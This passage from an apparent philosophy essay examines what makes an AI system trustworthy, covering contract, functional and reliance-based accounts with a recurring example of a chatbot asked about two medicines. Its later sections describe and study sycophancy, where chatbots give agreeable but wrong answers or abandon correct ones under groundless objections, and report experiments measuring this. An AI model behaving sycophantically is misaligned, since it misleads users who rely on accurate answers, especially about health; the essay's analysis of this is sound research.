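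"Be correct" is too vague to serve as a contract. Suppose a model sorts cases into two groups and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Nobody would trust it to be correct. Then an explanation of how it works shows that it is much more likely to be right about some types of case than others. Its accuracy has not changed, but a user can now tell when to believe it. Jacovi and Miller conclude that when people say they trust a model to be correct, they really trust that they can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The woman with the two medicines cannot do this if she does not know whether her combination is rare.

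They also distinguish *warranted* trust, which the model's trustworthiness causes, from *unwarranted* trust, which has some other cause. So someone who trusts a chatbot about medicines only because it writes fluently has unwarranted trust, even if its answers are excellent. To find out which kind people have, researchers can measure their trust in a model, make the model worse or better, and measure again. If their trust stays the same, it probably came from something other than the model's trustworthiness, such as an attractive interface.

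In Hawley's example, the colleague made the commitment, but with an AI contract it is less clear who did. Jacovi and Miller recommend the term partly because it implies an obligation on the developer to carry out "a prior or expected agreement". But they define trustworthiness only by what the model can do. A model might be able to keep a contract that no developer agreed to, or be unable to do what its developer promised.

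In *Trust in AI* (2022), the user defines the contract by specifying what she would like to trust the model to do. The model's trustworthiness score is the estimated likelihood that it will succeed. This is a sensible way to evaluate a model for a particular purpose, but it leaves out the commitment. You could write a similar contract about getting your colleague's leftovers and estimate how likely you are to get them, but he would have no obligation to give them to you.

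For the woman with the two medicines, the provider is the obvious party to have made a commitment. If it advertises the chatbot as a source of drug information, it has made one, and bad answers break it. If the terms of use tell people not to rely on the answers for medical decisions, the provider may have made no commitment to break. Hawley's view need not have the strange result that a company can become trustworthy just by adding a disclaimer, because a product that gives confident answers about dosage encourages the reliance that the terms warn against, and that encouragement may create a commitment too. Either way, we learn more from the account about the provider's trustworthiness than about the chatbot's.

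### Functions

Simion and Kelp want a norm that applies to the system itself. In their general account, someone is trustworthy to do something to the extent that they have a strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it. The context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition must be. For example, a physician's patients and her hospital's stakeholders may have different duties in mind when they call her trustworthy.

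To extend this account to AI, they need to show that a machine can have obligations, and they derive these from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood. If it fails to beat at a normal rate, it is malfunctioning, and we can say so without supposing that it has motives or has made a promise.

Artefacts can have two kinds of function. A *design function* comes from the designer's intentions, and an object can have one without fulfilling it, as failed inventions do. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife usually has the function of cutting in both senses, since its designer meant it to cut, and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well.

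When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one, because what matters first in a functional object is whether it reliably does its job. This lets them answer the examples of bad design. Earlier cancer-diagnosis systems recognised tumours, which helps explain why such systems still exist, so a system that cannot recognise common tumours is malfunctioning even if it follows its design perfectly.

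The account also gives a reason to include or leave out items on the familiar lists of what makes AI trustworthy, depending on the system. A system that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because people who are refused need to know why to improve their chances. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, because most would not understand the explanation. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* similarly treats trustworthiness as the set of capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly in its context.

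On this account, a trustworthy system must still be reliable, but its function determines what it must be reliable at. A navigation system that drains the car's battery 99 percent of the time is reliable at draining the battery, but not at anything it ought to do.

### Whether functions create obligations

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that having a function gives anything an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles. Although this person was made to navigate and has survived because she is good at it, she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why a satellite navigation system should be any different.

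In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to four critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer that a thing is not obliged to fulfil its function in all circumstances. A navigation system that nobody installs in a car has violated no obligation, because it only ought to guide people when it is working normally in normal conditions. This makes the norm more precise but does not answer Choi, whose navigator has no obligation to navigate even in normal conditions.

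A better answer is that "obligation" is too strong a word. An obligation would limit the navigator's choices about what to do with her life, but the navigation system makes no such choices. When we say that it ought to show the right route, we are stating a standard for judging it, as we do when we say that a heart ought to beat regularly. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) defends the account on this point, arguing that we often have obligations because of psychological features that machines lack, but that machines can still have obligations that come from functions.

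Choi also argues that doing more than one's duty can make one trustworthy. If two devices are equally disposed to navigate but only one is obligated to, he thinks the one without the obligation is at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that, on most theories, even acts that go beyond duty involve some obligation, and that extras which are not obligatory at all make no difference to trustworthiness. If two nurseries have the same record but one gives the children a sticker every week, parents may prefer that one without thinking it more trustworthy. If one serves more fruit, it may seem more trustworthy, but only because nurseries ought to give children healthy food.

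The nurseries are a convincing reply about extras, but Choi's objection depends mainly on the second device. That device resembles a recipe chatbot that happens to answer questions about medicines as well as a specialised one does. Kelp and Simion would have to say that the recipe chatbot is reliable about medicines but not trustworthy about them, although the woman would get the same answers from either. The difference appears only when the answers are wrong, because a wrong answer about medicines is a malfunction in the specialised chatbot but not in the recipe chatbot, which was never meant to give such answers.

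Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that a standard is not enough, because trustworthiness requires goodwill. She says people should look at the whole network of technology, designers, companies and institutions, since trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and organisations around it. She also objects that if AI systems themselves could be trustworthy, they could betray us, which she finds implausible.

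Kelp and Simion accept that we can trust AI systems and that these systems can betray us, because a system's function entitles us to expect things of it. They think Hawley's lunch example shows the difference between predicting that someone will do something and being entitled to expect it of them. They add that people ordinarily say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one.

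Ordinary talk about trusting cars is weak evidence, since "trust" there may just mean reliance. Someone can also think that a toaster ought to work without feeling betrayed when it doesn't. Betrayal was possible in the lunch example because the colleague owed the lunch to *you*. A functional norm specifies what a machine ought to do, but not to whom, if anyone, the machine owes this.

They have a stronger objection to Song's own view. A network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and all its technology is reliable, and those groups should not trust the network. Song, Savulescu and Dunn have since reworked the network account in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026).

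### Harmful functions

Carter's own objection concerns systems whose functions are bad for their users. He says the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. Researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate number of conspiracy videos. If fulfilling any function made a system trustworthy, this one would be highly trustworthy as long as people kept watching, and Carter thinks that cannot be right.

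One way to avoid this result is to count only *representational* functions, such as identifying tumours or faces, which involve getting facts right. But then AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for solving programming problems, would not be trustworthy either, because its function is to produce useful code rather than to represent facts. Carter sees no reason to group it with the recommender system.

In reply, Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, however terrible the act. Moral norms give us reasons to change such a system or stop using it, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

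The comparison suggests that the account is incomplete because it specifies the task but not who is trusting. The gang member is trustworthy *to his boss*, but nobody would tell the victim to trust him. Similarly, the recommender system may be trustworthy to YouTube but not to a viewer who wants accurate videos. Viewers and patients need a system that is trustworthy to them.

Rune Nyrup, another of the four critics, raised the same problem and proposed a different source of obligations. As Kelp and Simion summarise it, an AI system should meet the norms that ought to govern the social practices it takes part in, which are roughly the norms that would best help each practice achieve its social function. Kelp and Simion reply that this does not solve the problem of the recommender system, because recommending things that people will watch may also be a social practice, and the system may do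 it perfectly. They also reject the suggestion that playing human-like roles makes AI systems subject to moral norms, because machines that have replaced factory workers would then be subject to them too.

### To inform or to please

The function of the chatbot in the medicines example might be to inform people or to please them. Carter argued in 2023 that ChatGPT did not have a representational function, even though people used it to find facts, because its training favoured fluent conversation over accuracy when the two conflicted. He cited no evidence for this claim about training. It is at best an incomplete description of current models, because their developers also test them on factual questions, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

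Philosophers have several theories of where an artefact's function comes from, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists. They give different answers here:

- If it comes from the *designers' intentions*, the chatbot has the function of informing people, provided that its designers wanted it to give correct answers.
- If it comes from the *users' practices and goals*, the answer depends on the user. The woman wants information, but someone else may want company.
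- If it comes from the chatbot's *role in a larger system*, such as the provider's business, its function may be to attract and keep customers, whether by informing or by pleasing them.
- If it comes from a *history of selection*, it depends on why developers kept some versions and discarded others.

The last of these is the most important for Simion and Kelp, and the hardest to apply. Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong answer. In 80 pairs, the correct answer is also the more agreeable one, and the raters always choose it. In the other 20, the wrong answer is more agreeable, and they choose it 15 times. The raters have then chosen the correct answer 85 times and the more agreeable one 95 times, so training on their choices would reward agreeable answers slightly more consistently than correct ones.

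We can't tell from these numbers what the function is. A heart thumps whenever it pumps, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. If the raters wanted correct answers in every case and mistook 15 agreeable falsehoods for the truth, it is reasonable to say that training selected answers for being correct and sometimes failed. If they knew those 15 answers were wrong and still preferred them, training selected answers for being pleasing. Either case could produce the same record of choices, and even the same trained model.

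Selection continues after release, because providers keep products that people use. But people may keep using a chatbot because they believe it informs them, whether or not it does. An etiological function requires actual success. Quack remedies sold for years because buyers believed they worked, and that did not give them the function of curing anyone. Chatbots have had some success, since their answers to common questions are often right and people can sometimes check them. But if nobody notices when an answer about a rare drug combination is wrong, accuracy on such questions does little to explain why providers keep the product.

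Suppose the woman writes that she is in pain and hopes she can take both medicines tonight. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she can, because its training rewarded agreeable answers. If its function is to inform, it has malfunctioned even though its training produced exactly this behaviour, just as the cancer system was faulty even though it followed its design. If its function is to please, she cannot say that it failed, but on this account she still has no reason to trust it about medicines. By Kelp and Simion's reasoning about YouTube, it is not trustworthy about them because it has no function of informing people about them. She could still complain about the provider if the provider led her to think that the chatbot was a source of information, and Hawley's account explains that complaint better.

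A chatbot may also have both functions. Simion and Kelp hold that context, including the practical interests of the person who calls the system trustworthy, determines which obligations matter. For someone asking about two medicines, the relevant function is to inform.

The best argument that chatbots have this function may come from a different part of Simion and Kelp's theory. They hold that the practice of telling people things has the function of giving hearers knowledge. The practice survives because it has often done so, and it malfunctions when people say things they do not know. If a chatbot's answers now take the place of a pharmacist's in this practice, the norm against saying what one does not know arguably applies to them too, regardless of which answers the raters preferred. This argument is close to Nyrup's proposal, and it works better for chatbots than for recommender systems.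 The objection about factory machines does not apply, because this norm need not be a moral one.

### A norm without accountability

If trustworthiness is a disposition to meet functional norms, a definition of it need not mention accountability. A heart that beats irregularly is malfunctioning even if no one ever examines it. Similarly, a chatbot whose function is to inform people fails to perform that function when it gives a false answer about two medicines, whether or not anyone finds out, can question its provider or can impose a penalty. By this standard, the two chatbots in the earlier example, which differ only in whether anyone can hold their makers to account, are equally trustworthy.

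Accountability can still help make systems trustworthy, and for some kinds of system it may be part of the function. A system that helps a court reach decisions might malfunction if nobody could review its reasoning, just as a loan-scoring system may need to be explainable. But accountability would then be a requirement for systems of that kind, not for trustworthiness in general. Jacovi and Miller similarly treat accountability as the subject of one possible contract among many.

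The functional account adds something to reliability, because it distinguishes a system that has failed at a task from one that was never meant for it. This answers a critic who might object that such a minimal definition is only about reliability. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, think that earlier accounts of trustworthy AI either apply only to full agents or amount to no more than reliability. Their alternative requires a system to be competent, to respond to the morally important facts of the situation and to provide public evidence of both. They apply it only to systems that help to decide whether people qualify for some benefit or harm, such as a loan, so unlike the functional account, it would not cover the medicines chatbot.

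The functional account also depends less on accountability than Hawley's does, because a heart can malfunction without wronging anyone, whereas a broken commitment gives someone a claim to an apology. This makes the functional account a strong candidate for a definition of trustworthiness without accountability. It will not satisfy those who think a trustworthy source must owe something to the person who trusts it, although whether such an obligation would imply accountability is a separate question.

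## Trustworthiness as responding to someone's reliance

A functional norm specifies what a chatbot ought to do, but not for whom. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones builds her account around the person who depends on someone else. She starts from the fact that people can respond to being depended on. Someone who learns that you are depending on her can take that into account when she decides what to do. An embankment may lower the risk of a flood, but a river can't respond to the village beside it.

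Jones says we *count on* something when we build an expectation into our plans, so that we will be worse off if the expectation is wrong. The woman with the two medicines counts on the chatbot if she takes the second one because of its answer. If she is only curious, she may expect the answer to be right, but she isn't counting on it.

### Jones's definition

According to Jones, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would treat A's counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. A pharmacist meets this definition for her customers if she knows her subject and treats the fact that they will act on her advice as a compelling reason to get it right.

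A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, but it need not override every other reason. The pharmacist is still trustworthy if she leaves a customer waiting because a man has collapsed in the shop, but not if she does it to finish a crossword. Jones holds that trustworthy people either do what others count on them to do or have a good excuse, such as an unforeseeable obstacle or an even more pressing reason. She accepts that this leaves room for argument, since untrustworthy people can also claim that something more important came up.

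The definition describes a disposition, so the pharmacist can be trustworthy to someone who never asks her anything. She doesn't need to think "he's counting on me" every time, because much trustworthy behaviour is routine. But she must be able to tell when people are counting on her, and for what. Jones thinks people can go wrong by meddling when nobody is counting on them or by failing to notice when somebody is. A chatbot meddles if it urges a novelist to call an ambulance for a fictional character, and it fails to notice someone's reliance if it treats "I'll have both with my tea, then" as small talk.

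Jones calls this *basic* trustworthiness. People with *rich* trustworthiness also signal accurately what others can count on them for, which requires them to know the limits of their own competence. A well-calibrated chatbot would partly meet this requirement. Jones thinks certification boards and watchdogs can help people judge their own competence and show it to others. Accountability therefore supports trustworthiness but isn't part of it, since a pharmacist stranded on an island with one patient and no board or watchdog could still meet the whole definition.

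Someone can be trustworthy to one person at another's expense. Jones gives the example of a spy who has joined a genocidal army to help the people fighting it. Both sides count on him for opposite things, so he can be trustworthy to one only by letting down the other. A chatbot in a pharmacy chain's app could face a milder conflict if the chain counts on it to sell medicines and the customer counts on it to warn her against them. Proving that a chatbot is trustworthy to the company that runs it therefore doesn't prove that it is trustworthy to the customer.

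### Why goodwill is not enough

Baier thought that trust was reliance on another person's goodwill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that patients may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her, as C. Thi Nguyen recounts in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Jones once defended a goodwill account, but came to think that neither she nor Baier had said what goodwill was. If goodwill means friendly feelings, the account rules out too many trustworthy people. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means little more than some good motive, which may have nothing to do with the person who trusts.

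A version of Baier's view that instead requires only the absence of ill will faces an objection from Jones, who points out that she might feel ill will toward everyone on a bad morning and still come through for the people counting on her.

Jones thinks each motive on these lists can also explain why a person gives weight to the thought "he's counting on me". A friend may do so out of affection and a doctor out of conscientiousness, but both act for the same reason. She thinks fear can't explain this, because a frightened person is paying attention to the threat rather than to the other person's reliance. Her definition of trustworthiness therefore includes the response to reliance but not the motives behind it.

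On this view, strangers can more easily be trustworthy, because trustworthiness requires no affection, shared values or continuing relationship. This also removes one objection to trustworthy AI, since a machine would not need warm feelings towards its users, though it would still need to treat their reliance as a reason to act.

### Is "trustworthy AI" a category mistake?

Many philosophers think that no machine can do this, and conclude that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. Put in terms of reliance, their argument runs as follows:

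1. Trusting someone involves expecting them to recognise that you are relying on them and to be moved by it.
2. AI systems cannot recognise that anyone is relying on them, or be moved by it.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, and these systems are not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy.

The last step uses Jones's principle that trustworthiness is whatever makes trust fitting. If the argument is right, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems, so calling a chatbot untrustworthy is also a mistake. Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Zanotti and colleagues report that he called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

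The first premise depends on which account of trust we accept. Gambetta would reject it because he treats trust as only an estimate of probability, and Kelp and Simion would reject it because they think a system's function entitles us to expect things of it. The second premise is about what machines can do, and if it is true only of present machines, it doesn't support the charge of nonsense. Calling the number seven blue is nonsense because numbers can't have colours, but future engineering might produce a machine that responds to reliance. The argument would then show that today's systems, like newborn babies, lack something that trustworthiness requires.

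Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, defends the argument by asking what trust is for. Depending on other people makes us vulnerable, and trusting them reduces this vulnerability by letting them know that we are counting on them. If they are trustworthy, that gives them an extra reason to do what we are counting on them to do. A friend may keep your secret partly because you trusted her with it. But as Al writes in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, expecting your car to survive a journey doesn't make a breakdown less likely, and YouTube won't recommend better videos because you trust it. Trust cannot reduce our vulnerability in these cases, so Al thinks we should speak only of reliance.

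One objection is that people also trust dogs and hospitals. Al answers that dogs can respond to trust, and that a hospital can respond through its staff. He adds that if the staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, the hospital would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect. This seems harsh, since most patients would be happy with perfect care, but it is easier to accept if we imagine an emergency that the hospital's procedures don't cover. Indifferent staff would then have less reason to help.

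Al concludes that we should trust the people and organisations that develop and use AI, since trust and blame can change what they do. This fits Jones's definition well. A provider can treat the fact that people act on its drug advice as a compelling reason to test that advice, even if it doesn't know the woman with the two medicines.

Al also wants us to direct our trust at those we can hold responsible. Jones's definition doesn't include this requirement. A provider could take its users' reliance seriously in a country where no court would ever question the provider.

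### Who benefits from the phrase

A phrase can also do harm whether or not it makes sense. *AI vs "AI"* (Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, 2021) distinguishes AI as a technology from "AI" as a label people use to create an impression. It describes a call-centre company's proposal to watch staff at home through webcams, with an "artificial intelligence system" checking for rule breaches. In the authors' view, such a system only classifies images and checks rules, a job we would call mindless if a person did it. But the label makes the system look like a separate party with its own judgement, which puts the people who deploy it at least one step further from accountability.

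Lewis and colleagues see the same thing in the grades that an algorithm awarded to British A-level students in 2020. The public blamed the algorithm, although it had almost certainly done what its designers specified. They think there is little point in telling people not to trust machines, because people will trust them anyway. They also leave open whether a future artificial mind could bear responsibility. They object to companies that ask us to trust their systems and then say the systems are beyond their control.

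This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company calls its product trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the word is meaningless. The claim that chatbots can't be trusted can be just as convenient for a company. If everyone accepted it, a provider could tell the woman with the two medicines that she should have known better. How far the provider is responsible depends on what it built and what it encouraged her to do, not on whether people call chatbots trustworthy.

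### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives or moral obligations, but they want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI". They doubt that philosophers can settle the matter by comparing accounts of trust with examples, because people who disagree about what trust is also disagree about which examples count as trust. They suggest asking instead what the phrase is useful for. The EU guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and technical performance falls under only one. The others include transparency, fairness, human oversight and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues think the phrase is useful because it covers what we want from AI beyond accurate results.

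They propose one notion of trust for people and another for AI. Both are based on reliability, add an ethical element, and give some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and can't be certain what will happen. The ethical element may be goodwill or a moral obligation in people, while in AI it consists of features such as fairness and transparency. The researchers don't want a third notion for lifts and thermostats, because those machines are less autonomous, easier to understand and less likely to make decisions that change people's lives.

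This answers the charge of nonsense, because the new notion doesn't require a machine to have human motives. It is less clear that the notion is about trust. One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer less well on dark skin. That is unfair, but it also makes the software unreliable for patients with dark skin, and an account of reliability that considers who is relying on the software can already explain why they shouldn't trust it.

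A better example might be a chatbot that gives the woman correct answers about her medicines but secretly sends her questions to an insurer. She has been wronged even though the answers were correct. Still, we could call the chatbot trustworthy about medicines and untrustworthy with secrets, without needing a new kind of trust for machines.

The EU list includes accountability, but Zanotti and colleagues don't treat the list as a definition, so this doesn't settle whether trustworthiness requires accountability.

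Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, also extend trust to technology by analogy, but attribute trustworthiness to a network that includes people rather than to the artefact alone. This is close to Song's view, and it fits Jones's definition more easily, since the people in the network can respond to someone's reliance even if the machine can't.

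### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen rejects the assumption that trust must be directed at agents. He thinks people can also have another form of trust towards objects. To trust something to do a job in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that the thing will work and to resist reconsidering, though strong evidence can still change her mind.

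Nguyen noticed the difference between this attitude and reliance after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers as much as before and thought they were just as well-intentioned, but he couldn't stop worrying about them. Climbers go through the reverse. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on her rope, but she comes to trust it only after she has taken enough practice falls to stop thinking about it.

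Baier's test for trust was whether betrayal is possible, and Nguyen thinks our trust in objects can meet it. People say that their memory has betrayed them, although a memory has no goodwill and makes no commitments. He says this is because memory is part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like a failure within ourselves. We also make outside things part of our activity. We are annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but we react more sharply if a car's steering fails, because the car had become almost an extension of us. Nguyen doesn't claim that the car deserves moral blame.

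Some philosophers would say the driver's real complaint is against the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how their products work.

In Nguyen's sense, someone trusts a chatbot if she asks it about every new tablet and acts on its answers as automatically as she follows her phone's calendar. She may be wrong to trust it, but she isn't confused. Nguyen offers his account as an addition to theories like Jones's, so he can agree with Al that the chatbot doesn't respond to her trust.

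Nguyen's account is about trust, but Jones's pairing principle suggests a matching account of trustworthiness, on which something is trustworthy if it is fitting to stop questioning it. A rope, for example, would have to be very unlikely to break in normal use. Trustworthiness in this sense is a demanding kind of reliability, since a person who has stopped checking is less likely to catch a mistake. It doesn't include accountability, because solid ground can be trustworthy in this sense but can't be held accountable.

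Critics of "trustworthy AI" argue that neither kind of trust is a suitable goal. If trusting AI means not questioning it, they say, encouraging trust is negligent, because the people who deploy and regulate AI have a duty to keep monitoring it. If it means expecting AI to respond to our reliance, the goal is incoherent, because AI cannot respond in this way.

The charge of negligence is too general. Rope makers must keep testing their ropes so that climbers can stop thinking about them. Similarly, regulators can keep questioning a system that its users don't question. Users can also remain alert without checking everything. *Caveat usor* (2023) recommends combining Nguyen's attitude with *epistemic vigilance*, a disposition to suspend the attitude temporarily when a system shows signs of malfunction or unreliability.

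Vigilance works only if there are signs to notice, such as fraying in a worn rope. A fluent wrong answer gives the woman no such sign, so it would be unwise for her to stop questioning what a poorly calibrated chatbot tells her about her medicines. That doesn't show that unquestioning trust in a machine is always negligent, because better models could make fewer hidden errors.

### When reliance changes the answer

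The other half of the dilemma, like Al's argument, assumes that AI can't respond to trust. This is true of a car, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. Suppose the woman asks whether her two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot replies that they usually are. She adds that she is alone and will take both tonight if it says yes. It then asks about her doses and her kidneys, and tells her to ring a pharmacist before she takes anything. Her reliance changed the answer and made her safer. Al restricts his claim to "narrow AI systems", and a chatbot like this would be a reason not to extend it to other AI.

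The example is hypothetical, but models do adjust to some kinds of stakes. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often when the point penalty for errors was larger. Those stakes came from a scoring rule rather than from a person counting on the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the models respond to reliance.

To test whether a frightened person is really responding to someone's dependence, Jones takes away the threat and checks whether the response remains. Researchers could adapt this test for chatbots by separating reliance from the worried tone and mentions of danger that often accompany it. They could compare a chatbot's answers to a novelist who writes in alarm about a character's overdose and a woman who cheerfully mentions that she is about to take both tablets. The chatbot is probably responding to alarming words if the novelist gets the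 more careful answer, and to something closer to reliance if the woman does.

Jones's word "compelling" suggests a harder test. The woman might say she is sick of warnings and just wants a yes, or the company running the service might have told the chatbot to keep its answers short. If the chatbot then stops asking about her kidneys, her reliance has little influence on its answers. This test also helps to distinguish responding to reliance from sycophancy, because she is counting on the chatbot for a correct answer even though she hopes for a pleasant one.

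A chatbot that gives the same answer whether or not a user mentions her plans has not necessarily failed. It might ask every user about kidney problems, as a careful pharmacist would. Jones makes a similar point about Kant, whose neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If Kant found out that they were counting on him, he might keep the same hours, but now partly for their sake. This new reason would make no visible difference until a morning when he wanted to stay in bed.

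Even a chatbot that passed every such test might not be taking her reliance as a *reason*. For Jones, taking something as a reason means giving it a role in justifying what one does. A sceptic could say that the chatbot has merely learned to produce cautious text after certain messages, because human raters preferred it. But training alone doesn't prove the sceptic right, since children also learn to respond to other people's reliance from adults who praise and correct them. Jones holds that such background facts can explain why someone treats a consideration as a reason without showing that she really acts for a different reason.

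The sceptic has a better argument, based on Jones's claim that responding to reliance requires a mind that can make decisions in light of other people's beliefs and expectations. Some philosophers would say that a chatbot has this ability if it represents the user's reliance and uses that representation to guide its answers in the right way across many situations. Others would say that nothing can be a reason for a system unless something matters to it. Tests of behaviour can't decide between these views, because the two sides could agree about everything the chatbot would do. Asking the chatbot for its reasons wouldn't help much either, since it learned from text in which people often explain that they acted because someone needed them.

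This uncertainty affects Jones's account more than Al's. If the chatbot doesn't take the woman's reliance as a reason, it fails Jones's definition however well it behaves. But Al argued that trust has no function with AI because it doesn't change what the system does. If the chatbot reliably gives her a safer answer when she says she is counting on it, trust has reduced her vulnerability in the way he describes, whether or not the chatbot has reasons. Al would then have to argue that trust requires more than performing this function.

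## Trustworthiness as responsiveness to correction

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the two medicines that the combination is safe, and she replies that the leaflet in the box warns against it. A good pharmacist would read the leaflet and either change her advice or explain why the warning doesn't apply. This suggests that a trustworthy source can make mistakes, as long as it changes its answer when someone shows it to be wrong and keeps it when nobody has.

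### Three kinds of correction

*Correction in conversation* happens when a user objects and the model changes its answer. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that in a chat without memory, the correction lasts only until the chat ends. The model itself stays the same, so the next person who asks about the two medicines may get the same wrong answer.

After people report errors, a provider can *repair* a model by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a better source of information. The repair reaches everyone who uses the provider's service, but not copies of the model that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers.

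*Intervention* happens when someone with authority over the system orders a change or stops it. That person or organization might be the provider's management, a pharmacy chain that uses the model in its app, or a regulator with legal powers.

Correction in conversation, shutdown and repair place different demands on the model. In conversation, it should resist a mistaken objection. But if the people in charge decide to switch it off, it shouldn't resist even when they are mistaken, because they need to be able to stop it when they are right. Repair requires nothing from the model, since the provider does the work. How readily a chatbot changes its answer in conversation therefore doesn't show whether its provider fixes reported errors.

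### Correction and giving way

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions that each have two possible answers, such as whether two medicines are safe together. It gets 80 right. The user objects every time, so her objection gives no information about whether the answer is wrong. The result depends on how the chatbot responds:

| Response to the objection | Right at the end | Right among answers it keeps | Right among answers it changes |
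|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 80 | 80 of 100 (80%) | none changed |
| Revises 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 82 | 64 of 66 (97%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Revises 60% of answers, right or wrong | 44 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

A chatbot that changes its answer 60 percent of the time when challenged, whether or not the answer was right, does worse than a coin toss. One that changes mostly its wrong answers gains only two right answers overall, but its responses are much more useful to the user. She can be about 97 percent sure of an answer it keeps, and she knows to call a pharmacist when it changes one.

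More generally, suppose a model is right with probability p, and revises a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. After the objection, it is right with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w. Revising improves its accuracy only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p). A model that is right 80 percent of the time must be more than four times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time must be more than 19 times as likely. With the revision rates in the middle row of the table, a model that started at 95 percent would fall to about 80 percent. The more accurate a model is, the more accuracy it can lose by revising its answers in response to groundless objections.

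Real users don't object to everything. If the woman objects to 60 percent of the 20 wrong answers and 10 percent of the 80 right ones, she will object to 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Most of her objections are then correct, so a model with this information should change its answer even when she gives no reason. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the same standard, Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a belief should move given the model's initial confidence and how informative the source is. It describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than that belief's value as evidence justifies. This definition is good but hard to apply, because a chatbot seldom has information about how often a particular user is right.

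### Early experiments

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven kinds of classification task and then challenged their answers with one of five phrases that offered no evidence. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They changed 57 percent of answers after "I don't think so, are you sure?" but only 24 percent after "Are you absolutely certain about that?", though neither phrase contains any information about the question.

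All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they all lost accuracy. GPT-4 changed about 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Because 88 percent of its initial answers were right, it needed to be more than seven times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to avoid losing accuracy, and its accuracy fell by about 6 points. Every model would have been more accurate if it had ignored all objections.

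In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on five assistants. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the one they preferred, the kind of judgement that developers use in training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so training on their choices would reward both agreement and truth.

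### Too stubborn and too easily moved

Later experiments found that models can also be too stubborn, and that counting changed answers is a poor measure of either fault. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions. They reported sycophancy in 58 percent of cases, but in 44 percent the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in only 15 percent it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this measure mixes justified revision with giving in to the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) likewise notes that a model that adopts a user's correct belief may be updating as it should.

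The SycEval results are more worrying for medicine, where about 48 percent of the changes were for the worse, compared with about 10 percent in mathematics. One plausible reason is that a model can rework a calculation when someone challenges it, but has no similar way to check what it learned about a drug in training.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much models ought to change their minds when given another opinion. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave it an opinion attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose both its opinion and its accuracy. In some trials, they hid the first model's original answer from it.

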